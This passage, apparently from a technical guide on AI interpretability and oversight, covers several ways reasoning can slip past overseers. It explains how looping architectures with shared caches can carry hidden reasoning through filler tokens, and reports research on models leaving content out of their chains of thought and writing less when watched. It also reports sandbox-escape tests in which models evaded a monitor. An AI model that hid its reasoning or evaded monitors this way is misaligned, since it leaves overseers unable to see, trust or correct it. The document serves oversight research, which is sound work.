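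The figure of 2,360 for the looped agent assumes that each pass through the loop has its own entries in the key-value cache. Pass 3 on a new token then reads only what pass 3 stored for earlier tokens. Information can move to later tokens but never back to an earlier pass, so 10 passes per token is a true limit.

Storing separate cache entries for every pass takes memory, so designers can save some by letting passes share slots. Suppose there are 10 passes but only 5 slots per token, so pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 stored. On the next token, pass 1 reads that slot and gets a result from pass 6 of the previous token. The new token can build on this result for another five passes and hand its own result on in the same way. Over 100 tokens, the longest chain is about 500 passes instead of 10, and the illustrative agent's depth rises from 2,360 to almost 120,000. The 100 tokens the agent writes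 could be filler, with the reasoning carried through the cache.

An inspector therefore needs to know how the cache works as well as how many times the model loops. The formal definition handles this case correctly because it is based on the longest path through the whole computation, unlike the shortcut of multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of passes.

This detail matters in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model used a new technique that may have made its reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). The technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), which also translates a reply by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including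 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and he attributed the decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture. In that reply, he doesn't specify whether he means depth per token or over a whole answer, or how the cache works.

OpenAI acknowledges, in the safety report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour, but outsiders disagree about why. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. In an essay translated in 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, the technical writer Sebastian Raschka argues that looping doesn't explain Astra's shorter reasoning. He says a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so it backtracks less and needs to write less. His explanation fits the shorter text, but an overseer still has less to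 read.

### Possible steps and steps used

A network's depth limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, and a trained network may stay far below that limit. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, try to measure how much of its depth a transformer uses. They apply the network's own output step to the activations after each layer to get a prediction of the next word, then look for the layer at which this prediction settles close to the final one. Later layers change the prediction little, and in standard transformers many layers contribute very little.

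Frontier models have stayed at around 100 layers for six years, but Vegesna and Dahal argue that developers should build much deeper ones. In small training runs, a standard architecture needed 1.6 times as much computation as their modified one to reach the same quality, and they project a factor of 3.1 for the largest runs. If the projection holds, developers will have a strong commercial reason to give up the low depth that now benefits overseers.

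### What models solve without writing

Researchers test how much reasoning a model can do within its depth by giving it problems and forbidding any written reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) used easy maths problems that the model had to answer immediately. He reported the result as a time horizon, meaning how long a human would need for problems of which the model solves 50%. He estimated the human times by asking Claude Opus 4.5 how long a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, would need for each problem.

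UK AISI also used maths problems for the December 2026 trends report by Taylor and colleagues. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a student who is good at competition maths about 40 minutes. In the institute's earlier tests, models solved problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty. If Pachocki is right that Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4, extra depth is unlikely to fully explain the improvement. Astra probably also makes better use of each step, and an inspector who looked only at depth would have missed most of the change.

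However, a model that can solve maths problems that take a person forty minutes can't necessarily make plans that take a person forty minutes. A competition problem may take a student a long time because the trick is hard to find, while a model that has seen thousands of similar problems can recognise it in a few steps. To plan a route through the warehouse, the agent has to keep track of doors, pallets and its own position as each move changes them, and there may be no shortcut. A model could be much better at maths than at planning, or the reverse.

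### What makes silent reasoning improve

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) studies how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability. The first is the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, and the second is controllability, meaning how well a model can shape the content of its written reasoning when told to. A highly controllable model could leave out reasoning that would expose misbehavior.

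Some architectural changes improved silent reasoning, and so did lower perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text with N tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so the finding implies that ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary, even if nobody changes the architecture. Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, though they call both of their measures imperfect.

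The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with silent reasoning, and argues that architectural improvements can add to the effect. A correlation across models can't isolate the cause, because models with lower perplexity usually also differ in size and training data.

The evidence on reinforcement learning has shifted. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining. The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise controllability. The effect may depend on what the training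 rewards, so these results need not conflict, but the reassuring March result no longer holds in general.

凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI's tests also found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although the recent models struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests covered only models given explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

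### A test closer to an agent's work

In another of the institute's experiments, which tested actions instead of maths, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT.

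The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, which fits UK AISI's view that monitoring still works when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning.

The sandbox test is closer to planning than a maths problem is, but it does not measure silent reasoning directly, because the models were free to write out their plans and the monitor didn't see that text. A monitor with access to it might have caught more, unless the models had then written less. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

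## Finding a known variable in the internal state and testing that the agent uses it

When an agent leaves something out of its written reasoning, an inspector can look for it in the activations. This is easiest when the inspector can name the variable in advance, such as whether a door is open, and knows its true value in a set of recorded runs. The inspector can then use a probe to read the variable and an intervention to test whether the agent uses it, but both methods need controls.

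### Fitting a probe

For the warehouse door, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Define the variable exactly. The label should record whether the door was open when the agent last saw it, because the agent can't know about later changes.
2. Run the agent 2,000 times in a simulator. At step 40 of each run, save the activations h and a label, which is 1 for open and 0 for closed.
3. Set 1,000 runs aside for testing. If the inspector saves several steps per run, they must all go into the same set. Neighbouring steps have almost the same activations, so a probe could otherwise score well just by recognising the run.
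4. Fit a linear probe to the training runs and score it on the test runs.
5. Do the same with a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, and compare the scores.
6. Repeat the fitting under control conditions in which the probe ought to fail.
7. Change the activations and watch what the agent does.

The linear probe is

y = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s = w·h + b into a probability. Suppose h is (2, −1), and training has set w to (1.5, 0.5) and b to −0.5. The score is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe gives an 88% chance that the door was open. Training adjusts only w and b, so the agent's own weights don't change.

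For a quantity such as a ball's position, the inspector leaves out σ and reports R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the quantity's variance. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a probe that always guesses the average has an R² of 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative R².

If the nonlinear probe does much better than the linear one, the network may store the variable in a more complicated form, or the probe may be computing the variable itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

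### What the controls rule out

| Control | What the inspector does | What a low score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Trains the probe on the same activations with the labels in random order | Leaks between training and test runs, or a faulty scoring method |
| Control task | Gives every input of one type the same random label, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising | A probe flexible enough to learn arbitrary labels |
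| Untrained network | Trains the probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights | Information that passes through any such network, whatever it has learned |
| Raw inputs | Trains the probe on the observations themselves | A variable that the probe could read without the network's help |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task.

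Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every score between a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In some well-known results, probes read a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from a language model's activations with 94–98% accuracy. Garg found that a simple classifier trained on the wording of the conversations reached 92–98%. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model represents its users, although it may.

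### A probe that scores 96% and misses the door

Suppose the aisle leading to the junction is two squares wide, so that at step 40 the agent stands in either the left or the right lane. Through an oversight, the simulator nearly always opens the door in runs where the agent ends up in the left lane. Of the 1,000 test runs, the agent is in the left lane in 500, and the door is open in 480 of those. In the other 500, the agent is in the right lane, and the door is closed in 480. A probe that reads only the lane correctly predicts whether the door is open in 960 runs, or 96%.

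The inspector notices the problem, collects new runs in which a coin toss sets the door, and trains a new probe. All the figures are invented:

| Probe trained on | Door tied to the lane | Door set by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 96% | 94% |
| The same activations, shuffled labels | 50% | 50% |
| An untrained network's activations | 95% | 56% |
| The current observation only | 96% | 50% |

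The other two controls expose the faulty probe, but shuffling the labels doesn't, because it breaks the link with the lane as well as the link with the door. The probe's mistakes also expose it, since it is wrong in all 40 runs where the lane and the door disagree. On the coin-toss runs, the old probe's accuracy drops to 50%. The new probe recovers 88% of the range between the 50% floor and the 100% ceiling.

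An inspector who can't collect new runs can shuffle the labels separately within each lane. A control probe still scores about 96% on the old data, so the real probe's selectivity is zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method for probes that predict which of a language model's intermediate states will help it solve a task. States early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. When the researchers shuffled labels among states at the same position, the real probes still clearly outperformed the control probes.

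### Testing whether the agent uses the information

The new probe shows only that information about the door is present at step 40. Networks often carry information they don't need. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites language models that encode linguistic properties irrelevant to the task they were trained on. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it.

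The most direct test is to use the probe's own direction, w, as a steering vector. This formula reverses the probe's score:

h′ = h − 2(w·h + b)w / (w·w)

In the two-number example, the score is 2 and w·w is 2.5, so the inspector subtracts 1.6 times w. The new activations are (−0.4, −1.8), the score is −2, and the probe now gives a 12% chance that the door was open. The formula guarantees that the probe's answer changes, but the agent may not turn right.

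The inspector can also use activation patching, which replaces the activations with those from another run. This doesn't depend on the probe, but it transfers every difference between the two runs, so the donor run should match in everything except the door. These are invented results for 200 runs in which the door was open:

| Change at step 40 | Runs in which the agent turns right |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
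| Shift along the new probe's w | 168 |
| Shift along the faulty probe's w | 13 |
| Shift of the same size in a random direction | 11 |
| Activations from a closed-door run, same lane | 187 |
| Activations from another open-door run, same lane | 9 |

The inspector should also shift the agent's internal state towards "open" in closed-door runs and see whether the agent turns left. Without this test, the inspector can't rule out that the agent simply turns right whenever something disturbs its state.

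Random shifts can change behaviour too, so they are an important comparison. In the story-writing experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength. Compared with that random shift, pushing one way along the probe's direction raised the rate by 23.7 points, and pushing the other way lowered it by 17.8. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds stricter controls, which had almost no effect, while the real steering directions had a clear one. These controls include a direction computed from shuffled labels and a direction that disturbs the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real one does.

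Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give an example of information that a network holds but doesn't need. They trained small transformers to complete nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, the network needs to find the last bracket still open. Probes could also read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing that information from the residual stream barely affected accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points. Further tests suggested that the nesting information helps direct attention, so the network may use it even though it can perform well without it.

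A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the direction that best predicts a variable may not be the one the network uses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network that solves mazes. Removing probe directions from its state had little more effect than removing random ones, yet patching in the state from another run transferred part of that run's path. Testing only the probe directions would have missed the state's effect on the path. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction. The model's outputs changed, but not in the intended way.

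### Othello-GPT

Much of this method became standard through work on the board game Othello. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the current board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on move lists from 20 million random legal games. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the team removed all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on test games was still 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

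The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, while the rate for nonlinear probes was as low as 1.7%. Nonlinear probes on an untrained network had an error rate of about 26%. The researchers concluded that the trained network represented the board nonlinearly.

To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. The intervention also worked on boards that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

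*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board on its own rather than reading it from the network. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this. But a trained network could contain partial results that the probe then combines.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled the matter by changing the labels. The network plays both colours in turn, so they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" depending on whose turn it was. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy. The old black and white labels had been hard for a linear probe because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a weighted sum can't switch between the two. Adding a single vector at each layer was now enough to flip a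 disc, with 0.10 errors on average.

Later work has narrowed what these results establish:

- Garg built a floor from which player had placed each disc, ignoring all the flips. This reached 80% accuracy, more than the 74.5% of his linear probe for black, white and empty. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, a linear probe reached 98.6% and recovered 92% of the range above the floor. The network does represent the effect of flips, but the black-and-white linear score was no evidence of it.
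- *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to output the board often recovered only enough of it to work out the legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and a network trained only to predict moves has little reason to distinguish them.
- Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg themselves found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Editing the board still changed its late-game predictions, so it probably used the board alongside shortcuts.
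- *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on several variants of the game. A probe from one variant could steer predictions in another about as well as that variant's own probe, even when their directions were only moderately similar. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that w is the only direction that would work.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the original claim without relying on probes. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that a simple mapping could closely align the models' internal representations. This suggests that the models learned something in common, though it doesn't show that any of them uses it to choose moves.

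The strongest challenge to the idea that models use the states probes can decode comes from chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models and used an adversary to provoke illegal moves. In the models trained on the largest collection of human games, only 2–19% of the illegal moves provoked by one attack were legal on the board that a probe decoded from the activations. The activations therefore usually contained enough information to reject the move, but the model made it anyway. They also found that the changes to the activations that would most affect the move were almost perpendicular to those that would most affect the probe's output. They conclude that in most of the models the decoded board plays no causal role in predicting the next move.

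That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The chess study's probes read only the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board, while the successful Othello interventions also changed earlier layers. The study does show that a model can make illegal moves even when a probe reads the board accurately from its internal state.

### IRIS and DIAMOND

Many agents have to work from images rather than the lists of moves that board-game networks receive. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, which predict frames of the Atari games Breakout and Pong so that an agent can train on the predictions. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND uses diffusion, which produces an image by removing noise step by step.

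Zhang took the true positions and scores from the game's memory and trained probes on 10,000 frames per game. The table gives R² at the best layer for Breakout:

| Variable | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
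| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Zhang probed for the ball and both paddles in Pong. Linear probes for the ball scored about 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Nonlinear probes did little better.

A linear probe could read the paddle and score from the raw pixels, so those results don't show what the models learned. The ball results are more informative, but the baselines look too weak. With shuffled labels, a well-fitted probe should score about 0, but Zhang's scored about −0.5. The probes may have overfitted. If so, the pixels could contain more usable information about the ball than the score of −1.31 suggests.

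Most of the information about the ball was also available before the transformer processed it. The part of IRIS that turns images into tokens already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised it only to 0.85. All these variables are visible on the screen, so the experiment doesn't test memory the way the hidden door does.

To test causation, Zhang shifted activations in the middle of IRIS along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more (correlation of at least 0.96), and shifts along the paddle direction had about 16 times as much effect as shifts along a ball direction. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses the representations, but the evidence is weak. The test measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball or paddle moved the right way. Larger shifts in a random direction would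 probably also have changed the predictions more, and Zhang reports no such comparison.

Zhang also replaced each of the 16 image tokens in turn with zeros, an average token or a random one. The tokens' order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements. In Breakout, the token covering the score and some of the bricks mattered most, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. The link between a token's importance and the ball's position was moderate in Breakout and weak in Pong. These results support the claim that some regions matter much more than others, but not that the model follows the ball in particular.

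A high R² on recorded frames doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), which compares the two systems, IRIS generated Breakout sequences in which the score and bricks changed inconsistently between frames. Zhang acknowledges that both games are simple and two-dimensional, that probes on single frames may miss information about movement, and that shifting along one direction is a coarse test. Two games are too few to show whether the pattern holds for world models of three-dimensional or partly hidden environments.

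### Choosing the layer, the probe and the sample

Inspectors usually probe every layer, because results can vary greatly from layer to layer. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe had 0.91. An inspector who tried only a linear probe there would have concluded that the position was missing. Inspectors should choose the layer using separate runs, because picking the best of many layers on the test runs inflates the score.

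The layer where a probe works best is not always the best place to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that was perfect at every layer of Chameleon-7B, but interventions had the largest effect at layer 5. Patching one layer at a time can narrow the search for where to intervene. In the bracket networks, patching before the second layer's attention step restored almost none of the lost accuracy, while patching just after that step restored all of it.

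A linear probe is the best starting point. In the 2019 study of control tasks, linear probes for part-of-speech labels were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. But even a linear probe can memorise its training labels. With d activations, it can usually fit any labelling of d + 1 runs. A probe on the 3,072-number memory of the blind navigation agents could therefore fit random labels for about 3,000 runs, so a perfect training score on that many runs would not be evidence that the memory encodes the variable.

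The sample should include failures and unusual runs. In a maze experiment in *ALER* (2026), probes predicted the turn an agent needed to make with a score of 0.70 across all episodes, but 0.87 when the researchers used only successful ones. The higher score reflects what the agent remembers when it succeeds, so it is little help in investigating why the agent fails.

A probe can also fail in a new setting because the agent now represents the information along a different direction in its internal state. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) tests for this in a drone agent whose operator sometimes takes over. The researchers apply the original probe to the interrupted flights and also fit a new probe to them. If the original probe does badly but the new one does well, the agent has kept the information in a different form.

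Several patterns should make an inspector suspicious:

| Sign | Possible cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The score is high from the first layer on | The input already shows the variable | Probe the raw inputs |
| The mistakes fall in one kind of run | The probe reads something correlated with the variable | Collect runs that break the correlation |
| The score keeps rising as the probe gets bigger | The probe is computing the variable | Compare selectivity at each size |
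| Shifts in opposite directions have the same effect | The shift is only disrupting the agent | Try random shifts of the same size |
| The agent turns right but also drops its box | The shift damages other information | Use a smaller shift and test unrelated skills |
| Patching changes behaviour but steering doesn't | The network uses a direction other than w | Patch smaller parts of the state |

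## Checking an agent's predictions and plans several steps ahead

A probe shows what an agent's internal state contains at one moment. Many agents also predict what will happen over the next ten or fifty steps, and some choose their actions by comparing such predictions. An inspector can compare the predictions with what happens, measure how quickly they become inaccurate, and change something inside the model to see whether later predictions change accordingly. Checking whether the agent acts on its predictions requires a separate test.

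### How a world model produces a rollout

DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), learns an explicit world model. Its internal state has two parts: a recurrent state h, which the network computes without any randomness, and a stochastic state s, which it draws from a set of probabilities. At every step it updates them in turn:

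h′ = f(h, s, a)

s′ ~ q(s′ | h′, x′) when there is a new observation x′

s′ ~ p(s′ | h′) when there is none

The first line combines the old state with the last action, a, to produce h′. The encoder q then uses the new image to add what h′ alone could not predict. A rollout has no new images, so the dynamics predictor p replaces the encoder and the model feeds its own predictions back in. At each step, a reward head estimates the reward from h and s, and a decoder turns h and s into an image. In one demonstration, the model received five images of a maze and a list of actions, and predicted the next 45 images.

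A rollout can show what the warehouse agent remembers. Once the door is out of sight, the inspector can give the model a list of moves back to it and decode the frame the model predicts there. If the agent's state still records that the door is open, the decoded frame should show an open door.

Token-based models such as IRIS also have a decoder, which turns the predicted image tokens into pictures, but joint-embedding models do not. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint-embedding model in which an encoder turns each frame into a vector and a predictor computes the next vector from the current one and the action. Training pushes the prediction towards the encoder's vector for the next real frame. A second training term stops the encoder from giving every frame the same vector, which would make prediction trivial.

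To plan, LeWorldModel turns an image of the goal into a vector g and searches for the actions whose final predicted vector v minimises |v − g|². It has no decoder, so it never produces an image. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes this omission as a deliberate choice to keep such models from focusing on surface detail. An inspector can train a decoder afterwards, but it may fill in likely details that the vectors don't contain, as the floor-plan network for the blind navigation agents partly did. The inspector can instead apply probes to the predicted vectors.

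### Comparing the rollout with reality

The first check is to decode a rollout and compare it with what the real environment does under the same actions. The result depends heavily on which actions are used. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the world models of five agents. The rollouts looked consistent when the agents' own policies chose the actions, but when a controller trained separately in the real game chose them, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and one model failed to respond properly to actions.

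The team also trained new policies entirely inside each frozen world model and then tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21:

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The new policies also scored lower in at least 22 of 26 Atari games for each of the four agents tested more widely. This test is harsher than comparing frames because a policy can learn to exploit a model's errors, and each agent had only one training run. Even so, a high score is poor evidence of a good world model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents needed their models to be accurate only near their current behaviour, because training kept correcting the models with new experience. When they froze the models partway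 through training, the results only partly supported this explanation.

### Measuring how error grows with the horizon

Suppose each predicted step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by L, so that the error after k + 1 steps is

eₖ₊₁ = L × eₖ + ε

If ε is 1 cm and L is 1.1, an error that starts at zero reaches about 6 cm after 5 steps and 57 cm after 20. If L is 0.9, it never exceeds 10 cm. Two models with the same one-step error can therefore have very different errors over a long rollout.

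In a real network, L varies with the state. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) reconstructed LeWorldModel's rollout error from its one-step errors, using a linear approximation at each step. The reconstruction was off by about 10% at 5 steps and 49% at 20, so an inspector has to run the long rollouts and measure their error.

When a model's predictions are vectors, the size of an error is hard to interpret without a scale. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) divides the distance between the predicted and true vectors by the average distance between the vectors of unrelated states. A value of 1 means the prediction is as far off as a state picked at random, and both versions of the model tested in the paper ended up near 1.

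*LeHami* (2026) instead fits a probe to the encodings of real frames, freezes it and uses it to read position and velocity from each predicted vector. It then splits the squared error into parts due to a constant offset, a wrong spread and a loss of correlation with the true values. When LeWorldModel started from only one frame, its error came mainly from lost correlation. This can happen when predictions drift out of phase, like a pendulum that swings the right distance at the wrong time. A single error figure would not distinguish this from predictions that all shrink towards the average.

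A common way to detect bad rollouts is to train several copies of the model and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found that by step 50 the rank correlation between disagreement and physical error had fallen to 0.1–0.2, and that the number of steps elapsed ranked the errors just as well. When an object was shoved without the model observing it, disagreement flagged only 6% of rollouts. The copies had no basis for disagreeing about the shove because it was not yet in their input. Surprise, which compares the prediction with the next real observation, flagged 85% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it can be measured only after the event.

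### Testing the predicted effect of an action

A model can predict the usual course of events well and still be wrong about what difference an action makes. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tests this in three stages:

1. Can a probe read the variable from the model's encoding of real observations?
2. When the simulator runs different actions from the same starting point, can the probe detect the difference between the real outcomes?
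3. When the model predicts the outcomes itself, does the probe find the same difference?

The third result counts only if the model passes the first two stages, since otherwise the fault may lie in the probe. The tasks were Cheetah, a simulated running robot whose torso speed was the variable, and Finger Spin, in which a robot finger spins a hinged object. The table gives R² for effects five steps ahead:

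| Task and model | Variable in real observations | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel, 3 runs | 0.58–0.61 | 0.13–0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA, 5 runs | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel, 3 runs | 0.54–0.56 | 0.73–0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

An R² of −3.36 means that LeWorldModel's squared error on Cheetah was more than four times the variance of the real effects. Predicting that the actions made no difference would have been more accurate. The predicted vectors as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85–0.89 (1 would be the same direction). But the part that encoded torso speed moved almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7–2.6 times too far, a failure that comparing only whole vectors would have missed.

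The probe could barely detect the real effects on Cheetah, so the exact size of LeWorldModel's error there is uncertain. PreJEPA did not show the severe failure, and it appeared in only one of the three Finger Spin runs. But all eleven models predicted the outcomes less accurately than the same probe could read them from the real endpoints.

Accurate reward predictions do not rule out this kind of error. Across five sizes of another world-model agent, TD-MPC2, the reward error was small and nearly constant, but models with larger errors in the predicted task variables tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.90). The largest model had nearly the best reward predictions but the worst predictions of the task variables, and its score was very low. All five models used the same training recipe and task, so this pattern may not hold in general.

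Vakalis also found that, of six parts of DreamerV3's state, only the probabilities from which the encoder draws s carried the variable at every stage of training. A probe on the drawn value of s or on the recurrent state h could therefore wrongly suggest that the variable was missing.

A variable can also influence a model's forecasts even when a probe reads it poorly. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in mass, stiffness and drag. They divided the slope of the model's forecasts against drag by the slope of the true outcomes against drag. A ratio of 1 means the forecasts change with drag as much as the true outcomes do, and 0 means they don't change with drag. In one model, a linear probe read drag poorly, especially while the finger was touching the object, yet forecasts of how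 far a released object would glide had a ratio of 1.04. In another model, a probe read drag almost perfectly, but the model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

### Changing the state once and following the rollout

Suppose the inspector changes the door from "open" to "closed" in the warehouse agent's state at step 6, makes no further edits, and rolls the model forward along moves that lead back through the doorway. If the model predicts that the door is closed and the agent stays on the near side, its later predictions are consistent with the edit. If it predicts that the door is open again, the edit has faded or the model has restored the fact from another part of its state. If it predicts that the door is closed but the agent passes through, the model stores the door's state without predicting that a closed door blocks the agent.

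Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, measure whether such changes last. Earlier work had probed world models, looked for errors in their rollouts and compared real with predicted effects of actions, but had not tested what remains of a single internal correction once editing stops. The team ran each model twice from the same point with the same actions and random noise, and edited one copy at a single step. With q(k) as the quality of the predicted picture k steps after the edit, they calculated two gains:

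immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_untouched(0)

sustained gain = average of q_edited(k) − q_untouched(k) over k = 1 to 8

The tests covered DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, which uses a transformer, on the survival game Crafter, the pole-balancing task Cartpole and the platform game CoinRun. There were 229 editing points, each with three random seeds. The reference edit replaced the model's activations with those computed from the real observation at that step. The team compared it with ten fitted editors, which had to infer a correction without that observation. Gains are in percentage points, and only figures for the same task are comparable:

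| Model and task | Reference edit, immediate | Reference edit, sustained | Best fitted editor, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
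| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine cases, but in five of them the benefit shrank as the predictions reached further ahead. In one CoinRun example, the edit raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so about a third of the gain remained.

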